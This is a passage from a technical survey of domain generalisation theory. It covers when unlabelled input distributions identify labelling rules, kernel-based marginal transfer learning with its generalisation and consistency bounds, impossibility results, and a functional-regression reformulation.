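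E[ γ̃(X, P) · 1{f_full(X, P) ≠ f_DI(X, P_X)} ] ≤ R_DI − R_full ≤ Pr( f_full(X, P) ≠ f_DI(X, P_X) ).

The proof is the same as for the bound on the pooling gap. In the example with offsets and varying populations, x and the domain determine the label, so γ̃ = 1 and the two bounds are equal. The gap equals the probability of disagreement, which is one in six, as found above.

Theorem 3 also shows that a weaker condition than Lemma 9's is enough for classification. The gap is zero if f_DI and f_full agree wherever γ̃ is positive. The marginal must then determine the best label at each x, but not its probability. Under squared loss, the marginal must determine the regression function f_P.

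Computing this gap for a target domain requires labels. Without them, one can estimate it on the labelled source domains by holding some out, training a classifier within each on its own labels, and comparing it with a rule that receives only that domain's unlabelled inputs. If the within-domain classifiers are much better, either the marginal contains too little information about how to label the domain or the rule has not yet learned to use it.

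Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, ask instead when unlabelled inputs improve predictions over using x alone. They prove that the unlabelled set can help only if it carries information about the domain that x lacks, and the domain carries information about Y that x lacks. Their example is a classifier that detects diseases in magnetic resonance images and should work slightly differently for each brand of scanner. If the edge of a single image reveals the brand, further images add nothing.

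These conditions are sufficient when the unlabelled set determines the domain, but not in general. Suppose each hospital has one of two scanners and, independently, one of two conventions for recording a diagnosis. Both conditions hold, because a set of images reveals the scanner and the labels depend on the convention. But the set contains no information about the convention, so no rule can use the set to predict the labels better.

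### Four kinds of shift

In all of the usual shift models, each domain can be described by the parameters that vary, such as an offset or a class share. The condition of Lemma 9 holds if any two parameter values that give the same marginal distribution of inputs also give the same conditional distribution of labels given inputs.

Covariate shift satisfies this condition trivially because the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in every domain. But a learner also needs the target's inputs to lie where the sources have inputs, an assumption that *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes explicit. Outside that region, the learner has no source labels from which to estimate that shared distribution.

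Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class is fixed and only the class shares vary. If class k has input density p_k and share π_k, the marginal is the mixture Σ_k π_k p_k. When the densities are linearly independent, only one set of shares can produce a given mixture, and Bayes' rule then gives the conditional:

Pr(Y = k | x) = π_k p_k(x) / Σ_j π_j p_j(x).

For example, suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in the first class and mean 2 in the second. If π is the second class's share, the mean of all the inputs is 2π, so half the sample mean estimates π. The best threshold between the classes is 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π). It falls from 2.10 to 1.20 as π rises from 10 to 40 per cent, which is the range of the lymphocyte share among the patients in Blanchard et al.'s data.

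*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also assumes linear independence, but it treats a wider shift model and requires every class to occur in the target. A target class that the sources lack is harder to handle, because its density is unknown and could account for almost any difference between the marginals. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) restores identification by assuming, in one of two forms, that some region of inputs belongs only to the known classes.

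If the device changes the scale as well as the offset, so that X = sZ + b, and Z has the same known distribution in every domain, then the mean and standard deviation of the inputs determine b and s, except possibly for the sign of s. If Z is symmetric about zero, changing the sign of s leaves the distribution of X unchanged, so the inputs don't show which devices reverse Z. A threshold rule that is correct on the other devices gives the wrong label every time on those.

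Offsets and class shares can also vary together. In the two-class example, an input mean of 1.4 could come from equal shares and an offset of 0.4, or from a share of 0.7 and no offset. The variance, 1 + 4π(1 − π), is 2 in the first case and 1.84 in the second. But the sample variance has a standard error of about 2.4/√n, so it takes roughly a thousand inputs to distinguish the two cases this way. A rule that uses only the mean can't distinguish them at all, which is a reason to use a kernel mean embedding that preserves the whole distribution.

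Differences between annotators are the hardest case. In the sentiment data that Zhu and colleagues used, labels for the same sentence disagree about 40 per cent of the time. If annotators receive sentences at random, they all have the same marginal distribution of inputs, so it reveals nothing about their opinions. Facts about the annotator, such as age or where she grew up, may be more informative. Product reviewers, however, write the texts themselves, so a reviewer's style may correlate with how generously she awards stars. The theory has to take any such correlation as given.

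| Shift | What varies between domains | Does the marginal identify the conditional? | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Input distribution | Yes, trivially | Sources cover the target's inputs |
| Label shift | Class shares | Yes | Linearly independent class densities, no new class |
| Offset or scale | The measuring device | Yes | Fixed distribution of the true quantity, known sign of the scale |
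| Annotators | Opinions about the same inputs | Not if inputs are assigned at random | Input habits must go with opinions |

The table assumes that we know which shift has occurred, but with a single labelled source, the data may not be enough to tell. Suppose that the source has equal class shares and the target's inputs are distributed like a mixture with π = 0.1. The best threshold moves from 1 to 2.10 if only the class shares have changed, but stays at 1 under covariate shift, even though the marginal distribution of the inputs is the same in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves a similar result for estimating a classifier's accuracy, showing that a method that is consistent under covariate shift gives wrong answers under label shift, and vice versa.

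Domain generalisation has an advantage here because each of its N source domains is an example of a marginal together with its conditional. Someone with labelled data from fifty laboratories, for example, can check whether the best threshold changes with the mean of the inputs. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) also relies on several sources. It assumes that certain conditional distributions lie on a low-dimensional surface in all domains, including the target, so that a few mixture weights describe each one. With further assumptions, unlabelled inputs from the target then identify the target's conditional.

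### The causal objection

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give a general argument that the marginal P_X should often be useless for learning how to label inputs. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of the cause's distribution. In their example, the mechanism that splices genetic sequences is roughly the same across species even though the sequences differ. If X causes Y, then P_X is the distribution of the cause and P_{Y|X} is the mechanism, so neither contains information about the other.

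What does this imply for a new domain? If the mechanism is the same everywhere, we have covariate shift, and pooling is enough. If it varies independently of P_X, the best rule under squared loss is

E[ f_P(x) | P_X ] = E[ f_P(x) ],

where the marginal has dropped out of the right-hand side. This is again a single function of x, and pooling converges to it. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this as the worst case for their approach. So when X causes Y and the assumption of independence carries over to μ, marginal transfer learning has no advantage over pooling in the long run.

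If Y instead causes X, Schölkopf and colleagues call the prediction anticausal. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image that a classifier has to read. The mechanism is now P_{X|Y}, and a change in the class shares P_Y alters both the marginal P_X and P_{Y|X}. This is label shift, and the marginal determines the shares if no two distributions of Y lead to the same distribution of X. Blood cells fit this description better than the causal one, since a cell's type determines how it scatters light. In many problems, some features are causes of Y and others are effects, and *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) builds a method for such data.

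Schölkopf and colleagues tested their argument on published results in semi-supervised learning, where a learner gets extra unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as its labelled data. Before analysing one set of regression results, they classified the data sets by the direction of cause and effect. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.016) but usually made little difference in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). With seven data sets, 0.016 is the smallest p-value their two-sided test can produce. The evidence is modest because the classification was subjective and semi-supervised learning involves only one distribution. A later review, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), cites similar results for language tasks.

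### Why μ may still connect the two

The independence assumption concerns one mechanism and its input, whereas domain generalisation depends on how the two vary together across domains. A third factor may change both. For example, a hospital for the elderly has different patients and may also treat them differently, so the same symptoms could lead to different outcomes. Schölkopf and colleagues recognise such cases, and group data sets in which a hidden common cause affects X and Y with the anticausal ones. They also cite earlier work by Storkey on data sets that differ in the value of a common cause or in how cases were selected.

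Selection can create the connection even when the mechanism never changes. Let X be smoking and Y a chronic cough. Half the population smokes, and 80 per cent of smokers and 40 per cent of non-smokers have the cough. One type of clinic records everybody, and another records only people who smoke or cough, which leaves out the 30 per cent who do neither. In the selective clinics, 71 per cent of recorded people smoke, and every recorded non-smoker has a cough. The best guess for a non-smoker is therefore "no cough" in the first type of clinic and "cough" in the second, and the share of smokers shows which type it is. If both types are equally common, the best pooled rule is wrong in 27 per cent of cases and the best rule based on P_X in 22 per cent.

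How reliably the marginal indicates the conditional depends on μ. If μ also included clinics that record everybody in towns where 71 per cent of people smoke, the same marginal would go with two different conditionals. Causal knowledge can suggest whether to expect a connection, but measuring its strength still requires the check on held-out source domains.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

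*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learning from one labelled source and unlabelled inputs from one fixed target. It examines three common assumptions: the two domains have similar input distributions, some classifier in a given class has low error on both, and covariate shift holds. It proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

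One of their examples uses twelve equally spaced points, numbered 0 to 11. The target is uniform on the even points, all with label 1, and the source is uniform on the odd points, all with label 0. The classifiers are thresholds that predict 1 to the left and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds because the domains have no point in common. The marginals are similar, since the probability of any interval differs by at most 1/6 between the domains. Each domain has a threshold that makes no errors on it, but any threshold that makes no errors on the source mislabels at least five of the six target points. With more points, the marginals become more similar and the target error approaches 1.

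A better algorithm would not help, because a second target could have the same input marginal but label every input 0. This target satisfies covariate shift, and the learner sees exactly the same data. Any prediction at a target point is right for one target and wrong for the other, so the learner's error must be at least one half on one of them.

Stronger assumptions only partly help. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even then, the required sample sizes can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. But it also describes settings where most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, so such data are provably useful.

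Domain generalisation changes several premises of these theorems. The learner has many labelled domains instead of one, and μ links them to the target. Domain generalisation requires low error on average over μ, whereas an impossibility theorem needs only one bad pair of source and target. It also compares the learner with the best rule based on P_X rather than with the best classifier for the target.

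These changes do not make the two targets distinguishable. If μ produces both targets equally often, every rule based on P_X still errs half the time on them. If μ produces only the first target, earlier domains with similar inputs can show the learner that the label is 1. Blanchard and colleagues can therefore reach the lowest idealised risk without assuming covariate shift or anything like it, but the difficulty that Ben-David and colleagues identified remains in the gap between R_DI and R_full. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether assumptions of the kind used in domain adaptation could close that gap.

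## What has been proved about learning a predictor from the input distribution?

An algorithm has to learn how to use any information the input distribution carries about the labels. Each of the N source domains is a training example for this task, consisting of a set of inputs with their correct labels. Marginal transfer learning fits a single function f(P_X, x) to all the domains, and Blanchard and colleagues proved gap bounds and universal consistency for it.

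### The algorithm

Cell j of patient i has attributes x_ij and label y_ij. The algorithm first replaces the input x_ij with the pair (P̂_i, x_ij), where P̂_i is the patient's empirical marginal, computed from the attributes of all the patient's cells without their labels. The task then resembles ordinary supervised learning on pairs, but the pairs from one patient are not independent because they share the same P̂_i, and P̂_i is only an estimate of the true marginal.

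To compare two pairs, the method uses the product kernel mentioned in the discussion of pooling:

k̄((P, x), (Q, x′)) = k_P(P, Q) · k_X(x, x′).

Here k_X compares cells and k_P compares patients. Holzleitner and colleagues trace this construction to earlier work on multi-task learning.

The kernel k_P works in two steps. It first turns each marginal into its kernel mean embedding, using a kernel k′_X on inputs that may differ from k_X. It then applies a further kernel K to the two embeddings. A common choice for K has the Gaussian form

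k_P(P, Q) = K(m_P, m_Q) = exp( −‖m_P − m_Q‖² / (2σ_P²) ).

Finally, the algorithm searches the RKHS of k̄ for the function that minimises

(1/N) Σ_i (1/n) Σ_j ℓ( f(P̂_i, x_ij), y_ij ) + λ‖f‖².

The double sum is the training error, and the penalty works as in ridge regression. With squared loss, the method is kernel ridge regression on pairs. For classification with labels 1 and −1, Blanchard and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f), which is zero only if the prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1. This gives a support vector machine, a standard classifier with fast software available.

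By the representer theorem, the minimiser is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training pair. Grouping the terms by patient shows how it treats a target with empirical marginal P̂_T:

f̂(P̂_T, x) = Σ_i k_P(P̂_i, P̂_T) · g_i(x), where g_i(x) = Σ_j a_ij k_X(x_ij, x).

Each source patient contributes a function g_i of the cell's attributes. The prediction is a weighted sum of these functions, with more weight on patients whose clouds resemble the new patient's. The algorithm has to fit all the g_i together because each one also affects the predictions for similar patients.

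The embeddings of the two patients with samples 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3 are at a squared distance of 0.22. If σ_P = 0.5, the weight between them is exp(−0.22/(2 · 0.5²)) = 0.64. If σ_P = 0.1, it is about 0.00002, and the patients hardly affect each other. If σ_P = 10, it is 0.999. As σ_P grows, every weight tends to 1 and the prediction tends to Σ_i g_i(x), which no longer depends on the target's sample. This is pooling, the case of a constant k_P. Blanchard and colleagues choose the bandwidths and λ by cross-validation, so how far the predictor departs from pooling depends on the data.

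Exact computation soon becomes slow as the data grow, because the number of steps a kernel support vector machine needs grows at least with the square of Nn and at worst with its cube. Twenty patients with 1,000 cells each already give a kernel matrix with 400 million entries. Blanchard and colleagues therefore approximate Gaussian kernels with random Fourier features. They replace k(x, x′) with an average of cosines, (1/L) Σ_l cos(w_l·(x − x′)), with randomly drawn frequencies w_l. Each cosine can be written using sines and cosines of the two points separately, so every point becomes a list of 2L numbers, and a linear solver can fit these lists in time proportional to Nn. For the product kernel they use the approximation twice. They average the features of a patient's cells to get an approximate embedding, join this to x, and compute random features of the result. They prove that the error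 in the kernel is small with high probability if there are enough features, but they do not bound its effect on the risk. The guarantees below are for the exact kernel.

### Why the kernel on embeddings should not be linear

The simplest way to compare two embeddings is to take their inner product, K(m_P, m_Q) = ⟨m_P, m_Q⟩. By the reproducing property, ⟨w, m_P⟩ is the mean of w(X) when X follows P_X. With this kernel, the rules therefore have the form

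f(P_X, x) = E_{X′∼P_X} [ w(X′, x) ].

For a fixed x, such a rule is linear in the marginal, so if M is an equal mixture of P and Q, then f(M, x) is the average of f(P, x) and f(Q, x).

In some problems, a rule that is linear in the marginal is enough. In the example of the unknown offset, x − E[X′] is such a rule, and it has the right sign everywhere.

But a small change in the problem can make every linear rule fail. Suppose inputs in domain P are 0 or −1 with equal probability, inputs in Q are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M is an equal mixture of P and Q. Let the correct label at x = 0 be 1 in P and Q but −1 in M. Any linear rule that is positive at 0 in both P and Q is also positive there in M, so every linear rule mislabels 0 in at least one of the three domains, however much data it is trained on. The linear kernel is not universal, because functions in its RKHS cannot approximate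 every continuous function of the marginal arbitrarily well.

A Gaussian K removes this limit because it contains products of expectations. It is a rescaled version of the kernel exp(⟨m_P, m_Q⟩), which expands into 1 + ⟨m_P, m_Q⟩ + ⟨m_P, m_Q⟩²/2 + … . The squared inner product adds rules that average a function of two independent draws from the marginal. One such rule computes the variance, E[(X₁ − X₂)²]/2. Another solves the example above. The probability that two draws have opposite signs is 0 in P and Q but 1/8 in M, so 1 − 16·Pr(X₁X₂ < 0) equals 1, 1 and −1, as required. The higher powers average over more draws, and because every power has a positive coefficient, the resulting rules can approximate any continuous function of the marginal. Rescaling preserves this universality, so the Gaussian K has it too.

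Theorem 13 of Blanchard and colleagues shows that the product kernel is universal on pairs (P_X, x) if the inputs lie in a compact set (for attribute vectors, one that is closed and bounded), k_X and k′_X are universal, k′_X is continuous, and K is universal on compact sets of embeddings. All three kernels can be Gaussian. Measurements from an instrument with a fixed range satisfy the compactness condition, but normally distributed inputs, as in the offset example, do not unless one cuts off their tails.

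The consistency theorem does not cover the kernels that Blanchard and colleagues chose for the blood samples in their 2021 paper, which were a Gaussian K with linear k_X and k′_X. With a linear k′_X, the embedding keeps only the mean of a patient's cells, so the predictor cannot distinguish two patients with equal means and different spreads. The gap bounds below still apply to this choice if the measurements are bounded.

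### A bound that depends only on the number of domains

The most general guarantee holds in the weaker model mentioned earlier, which Blanchard and colleagues call the agnostic generative model. It assumes only that whole samples are independent draws from a common distribution. This suits electrocardiogram data, because one patient's successive heartbeats are unlikely to be independent. The number of points may also depend on the domain, as it would if sicker patients wore the monitor for longer.

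The risk in this model, written Risk_S(f) here, is the expected average loss on a new sample from the same distribution, when f receives that sample's empirical marginal. If every sample consists of n independent points from its domain, Risk_S is the same as Risk_n from the first section.

Let L and B₀ describe the loss as in the pooling bound, and let B_k² and B_K² be upper bounds on k_X and K. Theorem 11 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with norm at most R satisfies

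|Train(f) − Risk_S(f)| ≤ (B₀ + L·R·B_K·B_k) · (√log(1/δ) + 2)/√N.

This is the bound given earlier for pooling, with an extra constant B_K. The sample size n does not appear in it, even though the method uses estimated marginals, because the target's sample comes from the same distribution as the source samples. The algorithm therefore trains on estimated marginals that are just as noisy as the target's. This noise can make good predictions harder to achieve, but it affects training error and risk alike.

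The proof bounds D, the largest difference between Train(f) and Risk_S(f) over all f in the ball of radius R. The reproducing property implies that |f(P_X, x)| is at most R·B_K·B_k, so no loss exceeds B = B₀ + L·R·B_K·B_k. Replacing one of the N samples with another therefore changes D by at most B/N. Since the samples are independent, McDiarmid's inequality then shows that D exceeds its mean by more than B·√(log(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ.

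It remains to bound the mean of D. Let ℓ_i(f) be the average loss of f on sample i, and toss a fair coin for each sample to get signs ε_i = ±1. A standard argument called symmetrisation gives

E[D] ≤ (2/N) · E[ sup_f |Σ_i ε_i ℓ_i(f)| ].

The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the Rademacher complexity of the set of losses, which measures how well the rules can fit random noise. If for most coin sequences some rule has high losses where the coins show heads and low losses where they show tails, then the set is so rich that a low training error is only weak evidence of low error on new data.

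The next step replaces each average ℓ_i(f) with the loss at a single point chosen at random from sample i. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot reduce the complexity. The slope bound L then lets one pass from losses to predictions. For predictions from an RKHS ball, one can compute the supremum exactly. Write z_i for the chosen pair from domain i:

sup_{‖f‖≤R} Σ_i ε_i f(z_i) = R · ‖Σ_i ε_i k̄(·, z_i)‖.

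Squaring this norm and averaging over the coins removes the cross terms and leaves Σ_i k̄(z_i, z_i), which is at most N·B_K²·B_k². The supremum is therefore at most R·B_K·B_k·√N on average, and dividing by N leaves a term of order 1/√N.

The proof therefore keeps only one cell per patient. When the points within a sample can depend on each other arbitrarily, little else is possible, since a sample might consist of n copies of one point. Even if the points were independent, the variation between domains would leave a term of order 1/√N.

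### What it costs to estimate the marginal

Theorem 11 does not bound the idealised risk, and it does not apply if the target's sample is much larger than the sources' samples. In the experiment with rotated ellipses, for example, the predictor was trained on small samples that represented their distributions crudely, then applied to much larger samples that were almost exact.

For such cases one needs to know how much f changes when P̂_X replaces P_X. Blanchard and colleagues return to two-stage sampling, where the points in a domain are independent, and add a smoothness condition on K. Let Φ(v) = K(·, v) be the function that K assigns to an embedding v. There must be constants L_K and α, with α between 0 and 1, such that

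‖Φ(v) − Φ(w)‖ ≤ L_K · ‖v − w‖^α

for all embeddings v and w. For the Gaussian K, the squared left-hand side is 2 − 2exp(−‖v − w‖²/(2σ_P²)), which is at most ‖v − w‖²/σ_P². So α = 1 and L_K = 1/σ_P. A kernel with a sharp peak does worse. For exp(−‖v − w‖/σ_P), the same calculation gives only α = 1/2.

The change in a prediction then satisfies

|f(P̂_X, x) − f(P_X, x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k̄(·, (P̂_X, x)) − k̄(·, (P_X, x))‖ ≤ R·B_k·L_K·‖m̂ − m_P‖^α.

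The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second uses the product form of the kernel to take out the factor for x as B_k. If k′_X ≤ B′², the mean squared error of the embedding is at most B′²/n, so ‖m̂ − m_P‖^α is on average at most B′^α·n^(−α/2). Multiplying by the slope L turns the change in prediction into a change in loss. Theorem 15 has an extra factor of 2 because its proof uses a looser bound on the embedding error.

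Together with Theorem 11, this gives Corollary 16. For samples of equal size n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f with norm at most R satisfies

|Train(f) − Risk∞(f)| ≤ (B₀ + L·R·B_K·B_k)·(√log(1/δ) + 2)/√N + 2·L·R·B_k·L_K·B′^α·n^(−α/2).

The part with √N is called the domain term below, and the part with n the sample term.

An earlier preprint by Blanchard and colleagues bounds the same gap in a different form. Up to constants that depend on the loss and the kernels, it is at most

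((log N + log(1/δ))/n)^(α/2) + 1/√N + √(log(1/δ)/N).

The extra log N comes from the order of steps in the preprint's proof, which first replaces all N empirical marginals in the training error with the true ones. For a single domain, Hoeffding's inequality in a Hilbert space gives ‖m̂ − m_P‖ ≤ 3B′·√(log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For the bound to hold in all N domains at once, the proof sets each domain's failure probability to δ/N, which turns log(2/δ) into log(2N/δ).

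Using the true marginals, the preprint bounds the gap between the training error and the idealised risk in two steps. Given the domains, the labelled points are independent, and a Rademacher argument bounds the error from sampling within domains by a term of order 1/√(Nn). A similar argument bounds the error from sampling the domains themselves by a term of order 1/√N, which is larger, so the combined bound is also of order 1/√N.

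The journal version avoids log N because its proof does not require all the embeddings to be accurate simultaneously. The proof first bounds Train(f) − Risk_S(f), where estimated marginals cause no problem, and then needs only the average effect of an estimated marginal on the risk. If the sample sizes are unequal and fixed in advance, log N reappears because the proof must again treat each domain separately.

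### How large the terms are

The table gives the terms for δ = 0.05 and α = 1, without their constants. "Sample term with log N" is the preprint's √((log N + log(1/δ))/n), and "sample term" is the 1/√n in Corollary 16.

| N | n | Sample term with log N | Sample term | 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

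With 100 patients, increasing the cells per patient from 100 to 10,000 makes the sample terms ten times smaller but leaves 1/√N at 0.10. Adding patients shrinks 1/√N and leaves the sample terms unchanged, except for the one with log N, which rises slightly from 0.28 to 0.35, only as an artefact of the older proof.

The comparison also suggests how much data one can discard. With α = 1, the sample term is at most 1/√N, apart from constants, once n reaches N. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that a laboratory with far more cells per patient than patients can keep a random subsample of about N cells from each patient without losing much accuracy, and their experiments on blood cells are consistent with this. With α = 1/2, the sample term is n^(−1/4), so n must be about N² for the term to be that small.

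Because of its constants, the bound in Corollary 16 guarantees little at small sample sizes. The hinge loss has L = B₀ = 1, and Gaussian kernels with σ_P = 1 make all the kernel constants 1. With R = 1, the smallest norm with which a rule can output 1 or −1, and N = n = 100, the domain term is 2 × 3.73/10 = 0.75 and the sample term is 0.20, for a total of 0.95. Predicting 0 for every cell gives a hinge loss of 1 without any training, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the training error is below 0.05. With N = n = 10,000, the total falls to 0.095.

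Assuming a norm of 1 is also optimistic. Suppose the two patients with samples 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3 require opposite labels at the same x. Their embeddings are 0.47 apart, so by the smoothness condition a rule that outputs 1 for one patient and −1 for the other needs a norm of at least 2/0.47, or about 4.3. With R = 4.3 and N = n = 10,000, the total is 0.28. If the embeddings were 0.01 apart, the norm would need to be at least 200, and the bound would be useless with this much data.

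These figures are upper limits on the gap, and the true gap may be much smaller. The bound holds for every μ and every rule in the ball, including rules the algorithm would never choose. It is more useful for showing how the error depends on N, n and the smoothness of the rule than for certifying a particular predictor.

### Consistency without a speed

Turning a gap bound into a consistency result requires the set of candidate rules to grow with the data. In Corollary 14, Blanchard and colleagues do this by letting the penalty λ shrink as N grows. If the conditions of Theorems 11 and 13 hold, λ → 0, and λN/log N → ∞, then for every distribution over samples, Risk_S(f̂) converges with probability 1 to the lowest value that any function of (P_X, x) can reach.

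Only N has to grow, and samples of eight points are enough, provided the target also supplies a sample of the same kind. The risk then converges to the best that a rule can achieve from eight points, which may be well above the idealised risk.

To reach the lowest idealised risk, the samples must grow too. Corollary 16 gives convergence in probability to this risk, for equal sample sizes, when λ → 0 while λN and λn^α both go to infinity. N and n may grow at any relative speed. The preprint's conditions instead required N to grow faster than log n but no faster than some power of n, because log N appeared in the bound.

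The proof of Corollary 14 shows what consistency offers and why it includes no rate. Pick any ε > 0. Because the kernel is universal, some function f₀ in the RKHS has a risk within ε/2 of the lowest possible. The learned rule f̂ minimises Train(f) + λ‖f‖², and for f = 0 this sum is at most B₀. So ‖f̂‖ is at most √(B₀/λ), and the gap bound applies with this value as R. For large N the ball also contains f₀. Writing "gap" for the bound and "best" for the lowest possible risk, one obtains

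Risk_S(f̂) ≤ Train(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖² + gap
≤ Train(f₀) + λ‖f₀‖² + gap
≤ Risk_S(f₀) + λ‖f₀‖² + 2·gap
≤ best + ε/2 + λ‖f₀‖² + 2·gap.

The second line holds because f̂ minimises the penalised training error. With δ = 1/N², the gap is of order √(log N/(λN)), which goes to zero by assumption. The term λ‖f₀‖² also goes to zero, because f₀ is fixed and λ goes to zero. The excess risk is therefore below ε once N is large enough.

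How large N must be depends on ‖f₀‖, which the theorem does not bound. A smaller ε requires a better approximation f₀, whose norm may be much larger. In the offset example, the best classifier under hinge loss jumps from −1 to 1 at the threshold, but functions in a Gaussian RKHS are continuous and must rise over some width w. If k_X has bandwidth σ, this rise requires a norm of at least 2σ/w. Halving w doubles this lower bound and quadruples the corresponding penalty. The benefit of a steeper rise depends on how many cases lie near the threshold, which μ determines. A predictor that changes rapidly with the marginal also needs a large norm, as the example of the two patients with opposite labels showed.

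The norm can grow arbitrarily fast for some μ, so no rate holds for every μ. If the best rule were known to have norm at most R, Corollary 16 would give a rate. Minimising the training error over the ball of radius R would then leave no approximation error, and the excess risk would be at most twice the gap, of order 1/√N + n^(−α/2). But this bound on the norm is an assumption about μ, and it fails for the hinge loss whenever the best classifier jumps between neighbouring inputs. Blanchard and colleagues do not make this assumption, and they leave faster rates under suitable conditions to future work. Holzleitner and colleagues value the consistency result because it gives reason to hope for a small error on the target, on average over μ.

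The goal in classification is usually a low error rate, meaning a low share of wrong labels, rather than a low hinge loss. Consistency for the hinge loss implies consistency for the error rate, because when a rule's hinge loss approaches its lowest possible value, so does its error rate. Statisticians call losses with this property classification-calibrated, and the logistic loss is another example.

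### More than two classes

The bounds so far apply to rules that output a single number, which is enough for regression or two-class classification, but many problems have more classes. One of the blood-cell data sets that Blanchard and colleagues used contains eight classes of cell, although they kept only two.

A kernel classifier for c classes usually learns c score functions and predicts the class with the highest score. The simplest analysis bounds the error in each score separately and adds up the results, which gives a bound that grows in proportion to c. For many common losses, this bound is looser than necessary. The multi-class hinge loss, for example, depends on the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others. If no score changes by more than t, the loss changes by at most 2t, however many classes there are. Researchers have used this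 property in ordinary classification to reduce the dependence on c from linear to logarithmic, typically with a fixed limit on the combined norm of the score functions.

Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization*, proved a bound for a kernel method that learns from several labelled data sets and predicts on an unlabelled one. The bound grows logarithmically with the number of classes, c, which matches the best bounds for ordinary multi-class learning. They describe it as the first theoretical analysis of domain generalisation with many classes. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies log c by 3, whereas √c would grow tenfold and c a hundredfold. Generalising to a new domain therefore does not make the bound much more sensitive to the number of classes. However, a problem with 1,000 classes may still need a far more complex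 rule than one with 10, and so a larger norm, which the logarithm does not capture.

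## How does functional regression recast the problem as learning an operator?

Marginal transfer learning adds the input distribution to the features of each case. Functional regression instead uses the distribution as the only input and outputs a whole prediction function. Each source domain is therefore a single training example, and the task is to learn an operator (a map from functions to functions) that takes a domain's embedding m_P to its regression function f_P. Holzleitner and colleagues published this approach in March 2024.

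### What marginal transfer leaves open

Domain generalisation was recast as functional regression partly because marginal transfer learning lacked a convergence rate. Statisticians had already proved finite-sample bounds for functional regression, and under further assumptions these bounds apply to the recast problem.

The other motive was a practical limitation of marginal transfer. It uses the same kernel k_X on inputs in every domain, so its predictor always lies in the RKHS of k_X, whatever the target looks like. Suppose the regression function is a wave that repeats every 0.2 units in one domain and every 1 unit in another. A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth smooths away the fast wave. A narrow one can fit both waves, but it also fits the noise in the slow domain. Holzleitner and colleagues warn that adding several kernels together may make the regression unstable if the combination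 is guessed in advance, and they prefer to let each domain have its own kernel.

### From temperature curves to rainfall curves

In functional regression, each observation is a pair of functions. Lian (2012), in *Minimax Prediction for Functional Linear Regression with Functional Responses*, uses a standard example. Each of 35 Canadian weather stations has a curve of daily temperatures over the year and a curve of daily precipitation, and the task is to predict the second curve from the first. After centring both curves, the linear model is

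Y(t) = ∫ β(t, s) X(s) ds + noise(t).

The slope function β(t, s) is the weight of the temperature on day s in the prediction of rainfall on day t. A cold January can therefore affect the rainfall predicted for July.

To apply this to domain generalisation, replace the station with a domain, the temperature curve with the embedding m_P and the precipitation curve with the regression function f_P. The model of Holzleitner and colleagues is

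f_P = G m_P + ε, where (G m_P)(x) = a₀(x) + ∫ β(x, u) m_P(u) du.

Here x is the input at which we want a prediction, and u runs over all possible inputs. The model allows an intercept a₀, but the algorithm and the error bound set it to zero.

The noise ε is a function drawn anew for each domain, with mean zero and independent of the marginal. It is separate from label noise, which f_P averages out, and represents the part of the regression function that the marginal does not determine. If two hospitals have the same distribution of measurements but record diagnoses by different conventions, G m_P is the same for both but ε differs. When ε is always zero, the marginal determines the regression function. This resembles the condition P_{Y|X} = F(P_X) of Blanchard and colleagues, except that the map must be linear in the embedding.

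The weather station analogy is imperfect because a station measures both of its curves, whereas a learner has to estimate m_P and f_P from the n labelled points of each domain.

### The algorithm

The algorithm first fits an ordinary kernel ridge regression separately in each source domain, giving a function f̂_i for domain i. The kernel and penalty strength can differ between domains and can be chosen by cross-validation within each domain.

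Next, the algorithm computes the empirical embedding m̂_i of each domain's inputs and looks for the slope function that best maps the embeddings to the fitted functions. It minimises

(1/N) Σ_i ‖ f̂_i − ∫ β(·, u) m̂_i(u) du ‖² + λ ∫ ‖β(x, ·)‖² dx.

The norm in the first term is the squared difference between two functions, integrated over the input space. The norm in the second term is an RKHS norm, which penalises slope functions that vary sharply in u. For this step, Holzleitner and his co-authors follow an algorithm from Tong, Hu and Ng's *Non-asymptotic Error Bound for Optimal Prediction of Function-on-Function Regression by RKHS Approach* (2022), which allows functions of several variables.

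Finally, the algorithm computes the embedding m̂_T of the target's unlabelled inputs and applies the learned operator to it:

f̂_T(x) = ∫ β̂(x, u) m̂_T(u) du.

The minimisation looks formidable because the unknown is a function of two arguments. However, for any fixed x the objective involves only the numbers f̂_1(x), …, f̂_N(x) and the single function β(x, ·). It therefore splits into a separate ridge regression for every x, and all of these regressions share the same inputs m̂_i. Lian gives the solution in closed form, and rearranging it yields

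f̂_T(x) = Σ_i w_i f̂_i(x), where w = (S + NλI)⁻¹ s.

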